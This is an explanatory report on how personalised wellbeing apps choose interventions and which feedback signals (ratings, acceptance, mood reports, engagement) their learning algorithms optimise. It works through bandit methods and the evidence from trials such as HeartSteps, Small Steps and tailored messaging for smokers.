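# Learning from explicit user feedback versus engagement signals in personalised health and wellbeing systems

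## What a wellbeing app decides and the signals it can learn from

Personalised health and wellbeing systems are apps and messaging services that choose which exercise, message or reminder to offer a particular person at a particular moment. Some encourage people recovering from heart trouble to walk, some help people eat less salt, and many offer short psychological exercises for stress or low mood. Valentine, D'Alfonso and Lederman (2022), in *Recommender systems for mental health apps*, compare such apps with Netflix and YouTube. A mental health app also has a library, and software can save the user from searching it. But the app can also suggest a walk when the phone detects that its owner has sat at home all day. People may act on the suggestion, so a bad one can do more harm than a bad film recommendation.

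Many of these systems follow rules that experts wrote in advance. Others learn from each user's responses what to offer next, which requires a numerical measure of how good each result was. That measure could be based on how users rate an exercise, whether they take it up, what mood they report afterwards, or whether they keep opening the app. These signals often disagree. The question throughout this report is which of them a system should learn from to leave people better off, and how good the evidence is that learning from any of them does so.

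### The learning loop

An app for work stress might offer three exercises: two minutes of slow breathing, a ten-minute walk, and thought reframing, which psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. In the reframing exercise, the user writes down a worrying thought and looks for a fairer way to see the situation.

Suppose it is three o'clock on a Tuesday, and the user is at the office, has been sitting for two hours, and rated their stress 7 out of 10 after lunch. These details are the context. Three o'clock is a decision point, a moment when the system chooses what to offer, if anything. The app offers a breathing exercise, which is the intervention. Afterwards the user rates its helpfulness 5 out of 5, and the app stores that rating as the reward, the number a learning algorithm is designed to maximise. The app then updates its average rating for breathing exercises on stressful afternoons.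 If the four earlier ones averaged 3.5, the average rises to 3.8, and the app becomes a little more likely to offer breathing on the next such afternoon.

The feedback signal is the only part of the loop that reflects the designers' intentions. If they replaced the helpfulness rating with the fall in stress an hour later, or with whether the user opened the app the next day, the same system would run just as well but would be optimising for a different goal.

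A wellbeing app can reasonably choose to send nothing. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* that notifications interrupt people, irritated users gradually disengage, and people who get too many may stop noticing them. Their main example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages sedentary adults to walk. It could send a walking suggestion, a suggestion to get up and move for a minute or two, or nothing, and it always sent nothing when the phone's sensors indicated that the user might be driving.

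An app can also learn slowly. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure. The app makes a decision when the user arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, which the team expected to happen two to four times a week. The reward follows within 30 minutes, but the algorithm updates how it chooses only every two months, partly to let enough data build up and partly because the computing for each update costs money.

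### Adaptive interventions, bandits and micro-randomised trials

A just-in-time adaptive intervention adjusts the type or timing of support to a person's changing state, usually through a phone. It follows a decision rule that links the information the system has to the support it offers. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (2025) gives an example from a programme to help people stop smoking: every two hours, the software uses the user's reported stress to choose an easy coping strategy, a more effortful one, or no prompt. Experts can fix such a rule in advance, so an adaptive intervention does not have to learn. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a review of 62 of these interventions, found that over half relied on self-reports alone to tailor the support, while 13 used only data that devices collect in the background. Self-reports used for tailoring serve as context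 for the decision, as when a stress score helps to choose an exercise. Asking the same question an hour later could supply the reward that a system learns from.

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that picks one option at a time given the current context and learns from the reward of the option it picked. The name comes from slot machines, the "one-armed bandits" whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing. Lei, Tewari and Murphy (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, set the problem out formally. At decision point *t* the algorithm observes a context *S*ₜ, takes an action *A*ₜ and receives a reward *R*ₜ. It needs to estimate

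*r*(*s*, *a*) = E(*R*ₜ | *S*ₜ = *s*, *A*ₜ = *a*),

the average reward from taking action *a* in context *s*. It never observes the rewards that the other actions would have brought. Tuesday's 5 for breathing reveals nothing directly about the walk. The algorithm therefore has to keep trying options whose value is uncertain, and Thompson sampling, the commonest method in trials of this kind, does this by drawing a plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and picking the highest draw.

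Lei and colleagues also assume that an action affects the reward at its own decision point but not later contexts. This assumption suits a breathing exercise whose effect fades within the hour, but it suits reframing less well. A user who learns to reframe may be calmer at next week's decision points, and a plain bandit does not credit the reframing exercise for that.

A micro-randomised trial randomises each participant again at every decision point. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed the design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015). An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person once, so it can show whether a whole app works on average but is poorly suited to showing which part works when. HeartSteps had five decision points a day for 42 days, or 210 randomisations per person for its activity suggestions. Researchers could compare the steps people took after a suggestion with the steps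 they took when none was sent, between people and within the same person. A standard micro-randomised trial keeps the probability of each option at the value researchers set beforehand, whereas a bandit raises the probability of options that have earned more reward.

Practical details affect what such a trial measures. The 2015 plan for HeartSteps gave each decision point a 40% chance of a suggestion and proposed counting steps for an hour. Qian and colleagues report that users missed about one suggestion a day during piloting because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so the team raised the chance to 60%. The team also chose to count steps for 30 minutes instead. A 15-minute count might have ended before users had time to act, and over an hour, ordinary walking could have hidden the effect of a two-minute stretch.

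### The signals an app can record

One app can collect many signals at once. HeartSteps users could press thumbs up or thumbs down on a suggestion, or press "snooze" to stop suggestions for some hours, while a wristband counted their steps. A later HeartSteps trial, with cardiac rehabilitation patients, records physical activity, psychological and social measures, survey completion and app use side by side for about three months, according to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026). The designers still have to choose which of these becomes the reward. For the stress app, typical values would look like this:

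| Signal | Delay | Frequency | Effort for the user | What it measures directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of an exercise | Seconds after it ends | After each exercise, if the user answers | A tap | The user's opinion of the exercise |
| Acceptance | Seconds to minutes after the offer | Every offer | Almost none beyond responding | Whether the user took up the suggestion |
| Outcome report, such as mood or stress | Minutes to hours | Once to several times a day | A question or two each time | How the user says they feel |
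| Engagement signal, such as opening the app | Minutes to a day | Continuous | None | Use of the app |
| Sensed behaviour, such as steps | About 30 to 60 minutes | Continuous | Carrying or wearing a device | Movement that the device detects |
| Clinical scale, such as the PHQ-9 | Weeks | Every two to four weeks | Nine questions | Symptoms the user reports for the past two weeks |

The PHQ-9 is a standard depression questionnaire with scores from 0 to 27. Scores of 5 to 9 indicate mild depression, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 to 27 severe.

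The signals that measure health most directly arrive most slowly. If the stress app makes three offers a day, in four weeks it collects 84 records of whether the user accepted and perhaps one change in PHQ-9 score, which can't show how much each offer contributed. So designers usually use a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for the benefit they care about, though the two can diverge. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of learning systems in medicine, notes that the reward in this field is frequently a short-term behavioural proxy and that its link to durable health "remains a separate question".

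LowSalt4Life 2 shows how a team chooses a proxy signal. The app aims to help users choose low-salt food, but no phone sensor can detect that choice. The team considered asking users but decided against it because the questions would be a burden, many answers would be missing, and what people report about their diet may not match what they eat. Laboratory measures of sodium could not track individual shopping trips. The team instead based the reward on whether the user opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a store, since someone who opens it there may be looking up a low-salt option. Gonzalez and colleagues explicitly call this a proxy and plan to check after the trial whether it was suitable.

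The same record can measure the goal directly in one system and be only a proxy for it in another. Qian and colleagues describe SARA, an app for collecting daily reports from young people about substance use. Its researchers wanted completed surveys, so survey completion measured their goal directly. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* (2026), the plan for a trial of three kinds of reminder, likewise measures whether a person logs a meal within two hours. In the stress app, a completed check-in is only a proxy, because it doesn't show whether the app helped the user.

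### What users like, what they think helped, and what did help

Liking an exercise is a reaction to doing it, and the user is the authority on that reaction. Perceived helpfulness is how helpful a user says an intervention was. Answering well requires a judgement about cause, because the user has to guess how things would have gone without the exercise. Benefit is the actual difference the exercise made. Nobody can observe it on a single occasion, because the user either did the exercise or didn't. Researchers estimate it by comparing many occasions, or many people, with and without the exercise, and they randomise which ones get the exercise to make the comparison fair.

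The guess can go badly wrong, because people who feel bad often feel better later whatever they do. *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (2026) randomly assigned 7,505 US adults with elevated depressive symptoms to one of twelve ten-minute exercises or to a lesson about trout. In the trout group, the average PHQ-9 score fell by about 3 points in four weeks. The exercise with the largest effect on depression, an interactive version of cognitive reappraisal, lowered it by a further 0.76 points. A participant whose score dropped by nearly 4 points after the reappraisal exercise might credit the exercise with the whole drop, when on average it accounted for about a fifth.

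Suppose the stress app has run for several months with one user and has randomised its offers. These figures are invented:

| Exercise | "Did you like it?" (1–5) | "Did it help?" (1–5) | Evening stress, compared with similar days without an offer (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 lower |
| Walk | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 lower |
| Reframing | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 lower |

Breathing is short and pleasant. The walk produces a change that the user notices at once, so the user gives it credit. Reframing feels like homework and brings up an unwelcome thought, but the user handles the next difficult conversation better and goes home less tense, hours after giving the rating. An algorithm that works as intended will come to favour breathing if it learns from the first column, the walk if it learns from the second, and reframing if it learns from the third.

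*Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems* (Howe, Morshed and colleagues, 2022) followed 86 participants for four weeks. Participants rated the low-effort exercises highest, but the high-effort ones reduced stress the most. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) reports a field study that measured acceptance and self-reported stress reduction separately. Participants' feedback on the exercises was positive even though the exercises reduced stress less as the study went on.

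Approval is also a weak guide to which programmes are effective, because it is so common. *Acceptability of Digital Mental Health Interventions for Depression and Anxiety*, a systematic review, classed 55 of 64 quantitative studies of digital depression programmes as showing positive acceptability overall.

Asking separate questions helps a little. *Understanding User Perspectives on Prompts for Brief Reflection on Troubling Emotions* (2021) asked people to rate how useful a reflection activity felt and, separately, how troubled they were before and after it. On an 11-point scale, distress fell by 0.7 points on average with the reflection activity and rose by 0.4 with the comparison activity. The before-and-after ratings are outcome reports, in which users describe their own state without having to work out what caused it to change. Without the comparison group, though, the researchers could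 not have told the activity's effect from the passage of time.

The twelve depression exercises also ranked differently on star ratings, expected benefit and later depression. An exercise called Moral Elevation had the highest average star rating but ranked eighth on how credible and beneficial participants expected it to be. Interactive reappraisal ranked sixth on stars, third on expected benefit and first on depression four weeks later. These rankings are uncertain because the trial was too small to separate the exercises with any confidence. Even the reappraisal exercise's advantage over the trout lesson was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

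An intervention's measured benefit also depends on when it is measured. Of twelve exercises, an audio exercise called Reframing Negative Thoughts reduced hopelessness the most immediately afterwards, but four weeks later its effect on hopelessness was close to the weakest. Timing matters for behaviour measured by sensors too. Qian and colleagues point out that someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less for the rest of the day, in which case the 30-minute step count rises but the daily total does not change.

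## How ratings become choices

The simplest case of learning from ratings has two exercises and one yes-or-no question, "Did this help?" Suppose a user has answered yes 6 times out of 8 for a breathing exercise and 2 times out of 3 for a walk. Breathing has the higher rate of yes answers, 75% against 67%, but three answers are too few to rule out that walking suits this user better. The algorithm therefore has to determine how often to keep offering the walk.

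### Thompson sampling step by step

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for clinical trials that compare two treatments. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe the version for yes-or-no rewards in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. It assumes that each exercise has a fixed but unknown chance of earning a yes, and it keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of that chance. A flat prior, written Beta(1,1), makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Each yes adds 1 to the first number and each no adds 1 to the second, which gives Beta(7,3) for breathing and Beta(3,2) for walking. The mean of Beta(*α*, *β*) is *α*/(*α* + *β*), so the two means are 0.70 and 0.60.

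At the next decision point, the algorithm draws one random value from each distribution and offers the exercise with the higher draw. If the draw is 0.62 for breathing and 0.71 for walking, the user is offered a walk. Walking's distribution is wider because it is based on only three answers, so its draws vary more. If the draws were repeated many times, walking would be chosen about 35% of the time, which is also the probability, given the answers so far, that walking is the better exercise for this user.

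Suppose the app offers the walk and the user answers no. Walking's second number goes up by 1 and breathing's numbers stay the same. The last row of the table shows the result if the app had offered breathing instead and the user had answered no.

| | Breathing | Walking | Chance of offering the walk next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Beta(7,3), mean 0.70 | Beta(3,2), mean 0.60 | 35% |
| After a no to walking | Beta(7,3), mean 0.70 | Beta(3,3), mean 0.50 | 20% |
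| After a no to breathing | Beta(7,4), mean 0.64 | Beta(3,2), mean 0.60 | 45% |

A bad rating lowers walking's mean by 0.10 but breathing's by only 0.06, because breathing has been rated more often. With this little data, one rating shifts the probability of what is offered next by 10 to 15 percentage points. After a few hundred ratings, one more would hardly change it.

An algorithm that always picked the highest mean would offer breathing every time and learn nothing more about walking. Russo and colleagues call such algorithms greedy and show how they get stuck. For example, three options might have true success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. If the algorithm happens to try the 70% option first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises above the starting estimate of 50% for the others, and it may keep choosing the worst option forever.

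Adding a little random experimentation prevents this but wastes trials. In another of the tutorial's examples, option A has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, option B 400 times in 1,000, and option C twice in 5. B and C have both succeeded 40% of the time. Thompson sampling picks A about 82% of the time, C about 18% and B almost never, because after 1,000 trials B is almost certainly worse than A. Random experimentation would test B as often as C.

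A designer who expects breathing to help could replace its flat prior with Beta(5,1), which is equivalent to adding four imaginary yeses. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025) describes a field study whose designers gave each exercise a starting probability for each of ten activities. Breathing started at 0.84 for someone studying and 0.16 for someone eating, and the system never offered an exercise during an activity for which its starting probability was below 0.4. Thompson sampling earned a higher average reward with these starting values than without them, and participants reported a better experience.

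The basic method also treats the chance of a user saying yes to an exercise as fixed, although people get bored. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, built a bandit in which a message can become less effective each time the app sends it and recover while the app isn't sending it. They tested it on simulated users, with settings taken from an exercise and weight-loss trial, and it produced roughly 1,000 more steps a day than other algorithms. The simulated users followed the same pattern of boredom and recovery that the bandit was built on, so the gain would probably be smaller with real users.

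### Adding mood and time of day

The counts above ignore context. An app could keep separate counts for every situation, but two moods, four times of day and three exercises already make 24 sets of counts, and most of them would stay nearly empty. A linear contextual bandit instead estimates how much each feature of the situation adds to or subtracts from the expected rating. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health*, used this method for text messages. Their algorithm describes each possible offer *i* by a list of numbers *b*ᵢ and assumes that the expected reward is *b*ᵢᵀ*μ*, where *μ* is a list of unknown weights. From the past offers *b* and their rewards *r* it computes

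*B* = *I* + Σ *bb*ᵀ and *μ̂* = *B*⁻¹ Σ *br*.

Here *μ̂* is the best current estimate of the weights, and *B* records how much evidence there is about each combination of features. The identity matrix *I* starts every weight near zero. The algorithm then draws a plausible set of weights and makes the offer that scores highest under them:

*μ̃* ~ N(*μ̂*, *v*²*B*⁻¹), then choose the *i* with the largest *b*ᵢᵀ*μ̃*.

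The number *v* sets how widely the draws spread, and so how much the algorithm experiments.

The stress app can convert the 1 to 5 rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and use four features: a constant, whether the offer is a walk, whether the user reported low mood, and whether both are true. If the estimated weights are 0.70, −0.10, −0.15 and 0.20, breathing has an expected rating of 0.70 and walking 0.60 when the user is in a good mood. When the user is in a low mood, breathing falls to 0.55 and walking rises to 0.65, so the app favours the walk.

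The −0.15 for low mood lowers both exercises' scores equally, so it never affects the choice. The 0.20 does change the choice, because it applies only to walks in a low mood. Time of day could change it in the same way. If the designers added a feature for walks after dark and its weight came out at −0.20, the score for a walk in a low mood would drop to 0.45 after dark, and breathing would again score higher.

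These are only the central estimates. If the user has rarely taken a walk in a low mood, *B* contains little evidence about that combination, and the draws for its weight might range from below zero to above 0.40. The app would then try both exercises on low-mood days until ratings narrowed the range. An algorithm that tracks more features also has to experiment more, because *v* grows with the square root of the number of features in the formula that Kumar and colleagues use.

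### Pooling ratings across users

Few users give enough ratings to fit even four weights. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 1,100 users gave 813 ratings, and 79% of users never rated anything. A bandit that learned separately for each user would rely on its initial estimates for nearly all of them.

A single shared model applies what it learns from each rating to all users, so new users benefit from the start. However, someone with unusual preferences gets what suits the majority unless one of the recorded features explains the difference. A separate model for each user avoids that problem but learns slowly, and it can treat low ratings from one bad afternoon as a lasting dislike.

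A mixed-effects model comes between the two. It estimates a group average along with how far each person departs from it, and gives the personal data more weight as it accumulates. In the simplest form, the estimate for a user with *n* ratings is

*w* × (own average) + (1 − *w*) × (group average), with *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*),

where *k* is large when one person's ratings jump around a lot and people differ little from each other. Take *k* = 6 and a group average of 0.60 for walking. A user whose own average is 0.90 after three ratings gets an estimate of 0.70. If that average holds for 24 ratings, the estimate rises to 0.84. A user who has never rated a walk gets 0.60. MiWaves, a cannabis-reduction app for young adults that a later section describes, uses a model of this kind. A cruder compromise is to sort users into groups and pool within each group, and Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in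 *CAREForMe*, include such clustering in their design for a mental health recommender.

Pooling is common in digital health trials. In *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) say this is because trials enrol few people and the effects are small relative to the noise, since people receive the interventions during everyday life. Their running example is Oralytics, an app that works with a Bluetooth toothbrush and decides up to twice a day for ten weeks whether to send an encouraging message.

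They also found a serious drawback, which is that a lucky run of early results in a pooled bandit can change what the app offers everyone. In an ordinary trial, one person's results don't affect what another person receives, so chance differences average out as the trial grows. Zhang and colleagues show that with a pooled bandit, in some simple settings, common estimates of a treatment's effect would be positive in a fixed share of repeated trials and negative in another fixed share, however many people took part. Thompson sampling can cause this when the bandit's model is wrong or people's responses change over time, and both are likely in health.

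### Collaborative filtering and messages for smokers

Collaborative filtering also uses other users' ratings, but it relies on people with similar tastes instead of averaging over everyone. If two smokers rated the messages they both received similarly, the system predicts that they will agree about other messages too. It needs no description of the person or the situation. It predicts ratings but, unlike Thompson sampling, has no built-in rule for when to try a message whose rating is uncertain.

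Sadasivam, Borglund and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation*, used this approach to choose motivational emails for smokers. They first asked 100 current or former smokers to rate messages for influence, emotional response, relevance and preference. The four questions yielded similar information, so the team kept only the one about influence: "This message influences me to QUIT smoking." Then 846 people rated 20 messages each from a library of 261. Those 16,920 ratings cover about 8% of the possible pairings of person and message, and the algorithm predicts the rest. The best-performing version gives each person and each message a short list of hidden traits and predicts a high rating where the two lists match.

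The team also had data on how often each message had brought 900 earlier smokers back to a website. Adding this engagement data and other information to the ratings did not improve the predictions, so they built the system on ratings alone. But they judged each version by how well it predicted ratings, and the website visits might have been more useful to a model trained to predict quitting.

In a 30-day trial, the recommender chose emails for 74 smokers, and expert-written rules chose emails from the same library for another 46. The average rating reached 4 out of 5 on 73% of days in the recommender group and 44% in the rules group. The cut-off at 4 exaggerates the difference, since the averages over the first 12 days were 4.10 and 3.86, and the gap later shrank to 0.07. In the recommender group, 36% of smokers stopped smoking for at least a day, compared with 32% in the rules group, a difference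 that chance could easily explain.

A much larger trial then tested whether better-liked messages help people quit. In *Effect of a Machine Learning Recommender System and Viral Peer Marketing Intervention*, Faro, Chen and colleagues (2023) randomised 1,487 smokers to the recommender or the rules. Of those who answered the six-month survey, 35.4% in the recommender group had not smoked in the previous week, compared with 40.1% in the rules group. The difference was not statistically significant, and nearly half the participants did not answer. Faro and colleagues point out that the rules had already proved effective in an earlier trial and that the recommender had learned from far fewer people than commercial systems do. Even so, this is the largest test of learning from explicit ratings in this report, and it found no health benefit over the rules.

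*Evaluating the use of a recommender system for selecting optimal messages* (Chen, Houston and colleagues, 2021) suggests one reason. It examined 731 of the smokers in the recommender group. In the 30-day trial, participants had received gift cards for rating messages, and 78% rated all 30. Without payment, 38% rated none, and the average person rated 24% of their messages. When someone did not rate a message, the system sent it again, even if they had ignored it because they disliked it. Over a third of those who gave ratings described every message they rated as influential. Chen and colleagues conclude that the scores were so high and so close together that the system may have had little to learn from.

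They also report that the message after a low rating usually scored higher. That would happen even without any learning, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a more typical one.

The same paper reports that people who rated more messages were more likely to quit smoking. At six months, 27% of the most frequent raters had quit, against 12.5% of those who never rated. But these figures count everyone who missed the final survey as a smoker, and only 29% of the non-raters completed it, compared with 95% of the frequent raters. The pattern reverses among people who completed the survey, where about 35 of 82 non-raters and 40 of 141 frequent raters had quit. Neither calculation can show whether rating messages helps, because the people who completed the survey may differ from those who did not.

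### The Small Steps text-message experiment

Kumar and colleagues ran one of the few real-world comparisons between random assignment and a bandit that learns from helpfulness ratings. It was part of Small Steps, an eight-week text-message programme for people managing depression or anxiety on their own. Mental Health America, a US non-profit, created the programme with Northwestern University, the University of Toronto and Audacious Software, according to Microsoft's *Providing mental health assistance via text messages for young adults*. The messages include stories from peers, questions for reflection and prompts to try something, such as challenging a negative thought.

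After trying the system on 50 people, the team recruited 1,100 users through an advertisement on Mental Health America's website. Two or three times a week, users received a set of messages that the software assembled from parts. Each set used one of four types of interaction and could include a rationale for the psychological strategy, a web link, both or neither. A separate bandit could choose the option for each part, using context such as the user's mood, energy and recent activity. Each set ended with the question "How helpful were these messages?", which users answered by texting back a number from 1 to 5. For every assignment, the software gave the bandit and a uniform random draw an equal chance of making the choice. The bandits updated every five minutes.

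Across 8,521 assignments, the team received 813 ratings from 230 people. The table gives the average reward on the 0 to 1 scale, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Message | Bandit | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| With link | 0.790 (232) | 0.719 (202) |
| Without link | 0.716 (175) | 0.640 (204) |
| With rationale | 0.736 (282) | 0.710 (192) |
| Without rationale | 0.728 (167) | 0.703 (171) |

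Under both the bandit and the random draw, users rated messages with a link 0.07 to 0.08 higher, or about a third of a point on the original scale. The rationale made almost no difference. Across all the link ratings, the average was 0.758 for the bandit and 0.679 for the random draw.

Sending more links explains very little of that gap. Links appeared in 57% of the rated messages under the bandit and 50% under random assignment, and applying the bandit's share to the random-assignment averages would raise the overall score by only 0.006. Nearly all of the gain comes from the same kind of message scoring higher when the bandit chose it. A general rise in ratings over the months can't be the cause, because both methods ran side by side throughout.

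Matching messages to context could raise all the averages at once. If links please people in a good mood and annoy people in a low one, a bandit that learns this will send each version to those who like it. Kumar and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and report slightly higher rewards under the bandit when they broke the ratings down by mood. But the gain is probably too large for this to explain all of it. In any one context, always sending the better version instead of flipping a coin gains half the difference between the two versions. For an overall gain of 0.079, the difference would have to average at least 0.16 across contexts, twice the link's overall effect, even if the bandit chose correctly from the first message. In fact, it moved some users towards messages without links in the second month and then back again.

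The gap between the methods is more than three standard errors for the link but little more than one for the rationale, so chance is a weaker explanation for the link result. This pattern fits real learning, since a bandit can improve results more where the choice matters to users.

A difference in who replied is harder to rule out. Kumar and colleagues report similar reply rates for messages with and without a link (22% and 20% in the subset they tabulate), but they do not compare reply rates under the bandit and under random assignment. There were 449 rationale ratings under the bandit and 363 under random assignment. A fair coin would produce a split this uneven less than once in 300 times, so either people replied more often to the bandit's choices or the software did not divide the messages evenly. The link ratings split 407 to 406, but the two sets could still have come from different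 people, or from people in different moods. With more than 90% of the ratings missing, a small change in who answers could produce much of the gain. *Designing Digital Mental Health Interventions to Meet the Needs of Older Adolescents*, which used a three-week version of Small Steps, reports that users who engaged more also received more messages, which would further increase keen users' share of the ratings.

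The experiment is fairly good evidence that links raise ratings, and suggestive evidence that the bandit raised them further. It did not test whether anyone felt better. The paper reports ratings and replies, but does not report changes in symptoms.

### What adaptive assignment costs researchers

A bandit sends fewer people the options that seem worse, which leaves researchers less data for comparing them. Before the main deployment, Kumar and colleagues used simulations to measure how this affects statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real difference. When one message version was better by an eighth of the reward scale, a study with 100 observations detected the difference 87% of the time under random assignment and 72% under the bandit. With 1,000 observations, the figures were 100% and 97%.

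The loss was much worse for some questions. In another simulation, a rationale raised the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.875 for people in a good mood and lowered it from 0.25 to 0 for people in a low mood. The bandit learned to send rationales mainly to people in a good mood, and gained 0.14 in average reward for them. But because few people in a low mood saw a rationale and few in a good mood went without one, the data provided little evidence of the effect of mood itself. Random assignment detected that effect 95% of the time with 100 observations and every time with 1,000. With the bandit, the detection rate rose only from 41% to 47%.

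False alarms were a smaller problem. When the two versions were identical, the bandit's data wrongly showed a difference 7% of the time with 1,000 observations, compared with 4% for random assignment. Running both methods side by side, as the Small Steps team did, provides randomly assigned data for half of the analysis, but the assignments in that half do not benefit from what the bandit has learned.

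### Small Steps since 2024

The largest later study of the programme, *Framing Helper Therapy to Support User Engagement* (Liu, Patil and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3,817 people whom the public version of Small Steps asked to write a supportive message to someone with depression. The software chose the wording of the request uniformly at random instead of using a bandit. Wording that stressed the benefit to the writer increased the rate at which people wrote something by up to 4.6% over other wordings. Random assignment also let the researchers compare wordings for particular groups of users, which would have been harder with the uneven data from a bandit.

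A pilot trial has since tested the adaptive version's effect on depression scores. According to a copy of its registration on the trial-listing site Syfrah, the trial planned to enrol 100 people with at least moderate symptoms. Of these, 40 would get daily messages in styles chosen by a learning algorithm, 40 would get styles chosen at random, and 20 would get links to educational material. The algorithm aims to maximise engagement and also learns from message ratings, while the trial's main outcome is the PHQ-9 depression score. With 40 people in each messaging group, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large difference between them, about 0.6 standard deviations. It finished in December 2025, and the record, last updated in April 2026, shows no results. Veeva's *digital mental health service for non treatment seeking young adults* lists an earlier feasibility trial that also compared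 adaptive with non-personalised texts.

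## What acceptance, choice and completion reveal about preference

Four out of five Small Steps users never rated a message, but software can log how every user responds to an offer, even if they ignore it. A system can learn from these responses without asking users anything. Its designers still have to decide what each response means, and most responses have more than one plausible cause.

| What the user does | Usual interpretation | Another possible cause |
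|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Prefers the exercise to doing nothing | It was short, or first on the screen |
| Dismisses | Dislikes the exercise | A meeting was about to start |
| Postpones | Wants to do it later | Doesn't want to admit giving up |
| Swaps it for another | Prefers the replacement | Did the first one yesterday |
| Finishes | Found it worthwhile | It took only two minutes |
| Repeats it unprompted | Values it | Doesn't know what else the app contains |

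### The logit choice model

The logit model is a standard way to turn choices into estimated preferences. It gives each option *i* a value *v*ᵢ and sets the chance of choosing it at

*P*(*i*) = exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ),

where the sum covers every option on offer. If the stress app shows breathing with a value of 1.0 and a walk with a value of 0.5, the exponentials are 2.72 and 1.65, so the user picks breathing 62% of the time and the walk 38%. The lower-valued option still wins sometimes because its appeal varies from day to day for reasons that the app doesn't record, such as sore legs or sunshine.

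An app can reverse this calculation to estimate values from choices. If a user picks breathing 62 times out of 100, the estimated difference in value is about ln(62/38) = 0.49. An app can also update its estimates after each choice, raising the value of the chosen option in proportion to how unlikely the choice was. With a step size of 0.2, one choice of the walk raises its value to 0.62 and lowers breathing's to 0.88, so the predicted chance of breathing falls from 62% to 56%.

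Only differences between values affect these probabilities, so choices between two exercises can't show whether the user wants either. The app needs to offer "neither" as well. If that option has a value of 0, the user above picks breathing 51% of the time, the walk 31% of the time, and otherwise neither. A user with values of −1.0 and −1.5 would choose between breathing and the walk in the same proportion, but would turn both down 63% of the time.

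The model also implies that adding a third option never changes the ratio between the first two, which is often false. Suppose the app adds a second breathing exercise almost identical to the first. People who wanted a walk still want one, so the walk keeps its 38% and the two breathing exercises get 31% each. The fitted model now ranks the walk above either breathing exercise, although nobody's tastes have changed. Mixed logit, a version that lets values differ between people, reduces this problem.

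### Options the user never had

People can choose only from the options the app has decided to show them. If the app shows an exercise often, people will accept it more times, and a system that learns from total acceptances will then show it even more. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) calls this overexposure and distinguishes it from competition, in which people choose an item more or less often depending on how popular the alternatives beside it are. Both are forms of exposure bias.

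One way to reduce exposure bias is to record the options a user saw but passed over along with the one they chose, such as "chose breathing over a walk" instead of "did breathing". *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (2024) reports that fitting choice models to such records reduced the bias, and that none of the models compared was clearly better than the others.

Even a complete log shows only the options on the screen, and the user may not have been able to do all of them. Suppose a user chooses the walk 60% of the time when both exercises are possible, but rain or a meeting rules it out on 40% of days. They will choose breathing 64% of the time overall, and the logit model will rank breathing first. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses this kind of error in robots that learn from human feedback. The error is sometimes harmless on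 average. The inferences are worst when the robot's list of the person's options includes the best option, which the person doesn't actually have, and omits others that the person does have. The stress app would be in that position if rain ruled out the walk and the user phoned a friend instead.

Position also affects acceptance, because people look at the top of a screen more often than further down. A simple correction treats the acceptance rate as the chance that a user looks at an option multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have looked. Suppose users look at the top slot 90% of the time and the second slot 50% of the time. If a breathing exercise in the top slot has a 36% acceptance rate and a walk in the second slot has a 25% rate, users accepted the breathing exercise 40% of the times they saw it and the walk 50%. To estimate how often people look at each slot, designers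 can randomise the order and measure how much more often users accept the same exercise when it comes first.

### Easy exercises and bad moments

People are more likely to accept and complete activities that take less effort. *Micro-Health Interventions* (2025) tested one-minute prompts and found that people completed physical ones, such as stretching or sipping water, more easily than prompts to reflect on gratitude or check in on their emotions. An app that learned from completion would tend to drop the reflective prompts, even if they helped more, as the high-effort exercises did in the trial by Howe and colleagues.

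Easy suggestions have an advantage, because an exercise only helps people who do it. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Mobile Phone–Based Auto-Personalized Physical Activity Recommendations* describes an app for chronic pain whose bandit favours gentle activities that the user already does often. People in pain may be afraid of exercise, and a familiar walk is less daunting than the gym. But a suggestion that users accept more often can still help them less overall. If a user accepts a breathing exercise 60% of the time and it lowers stress by 0.3 points, each offer lowers stress by 0.18 points on average. A reframing exercise that lowers stress by 0.9 points would help more if the user accepted it more than 20% of the time.

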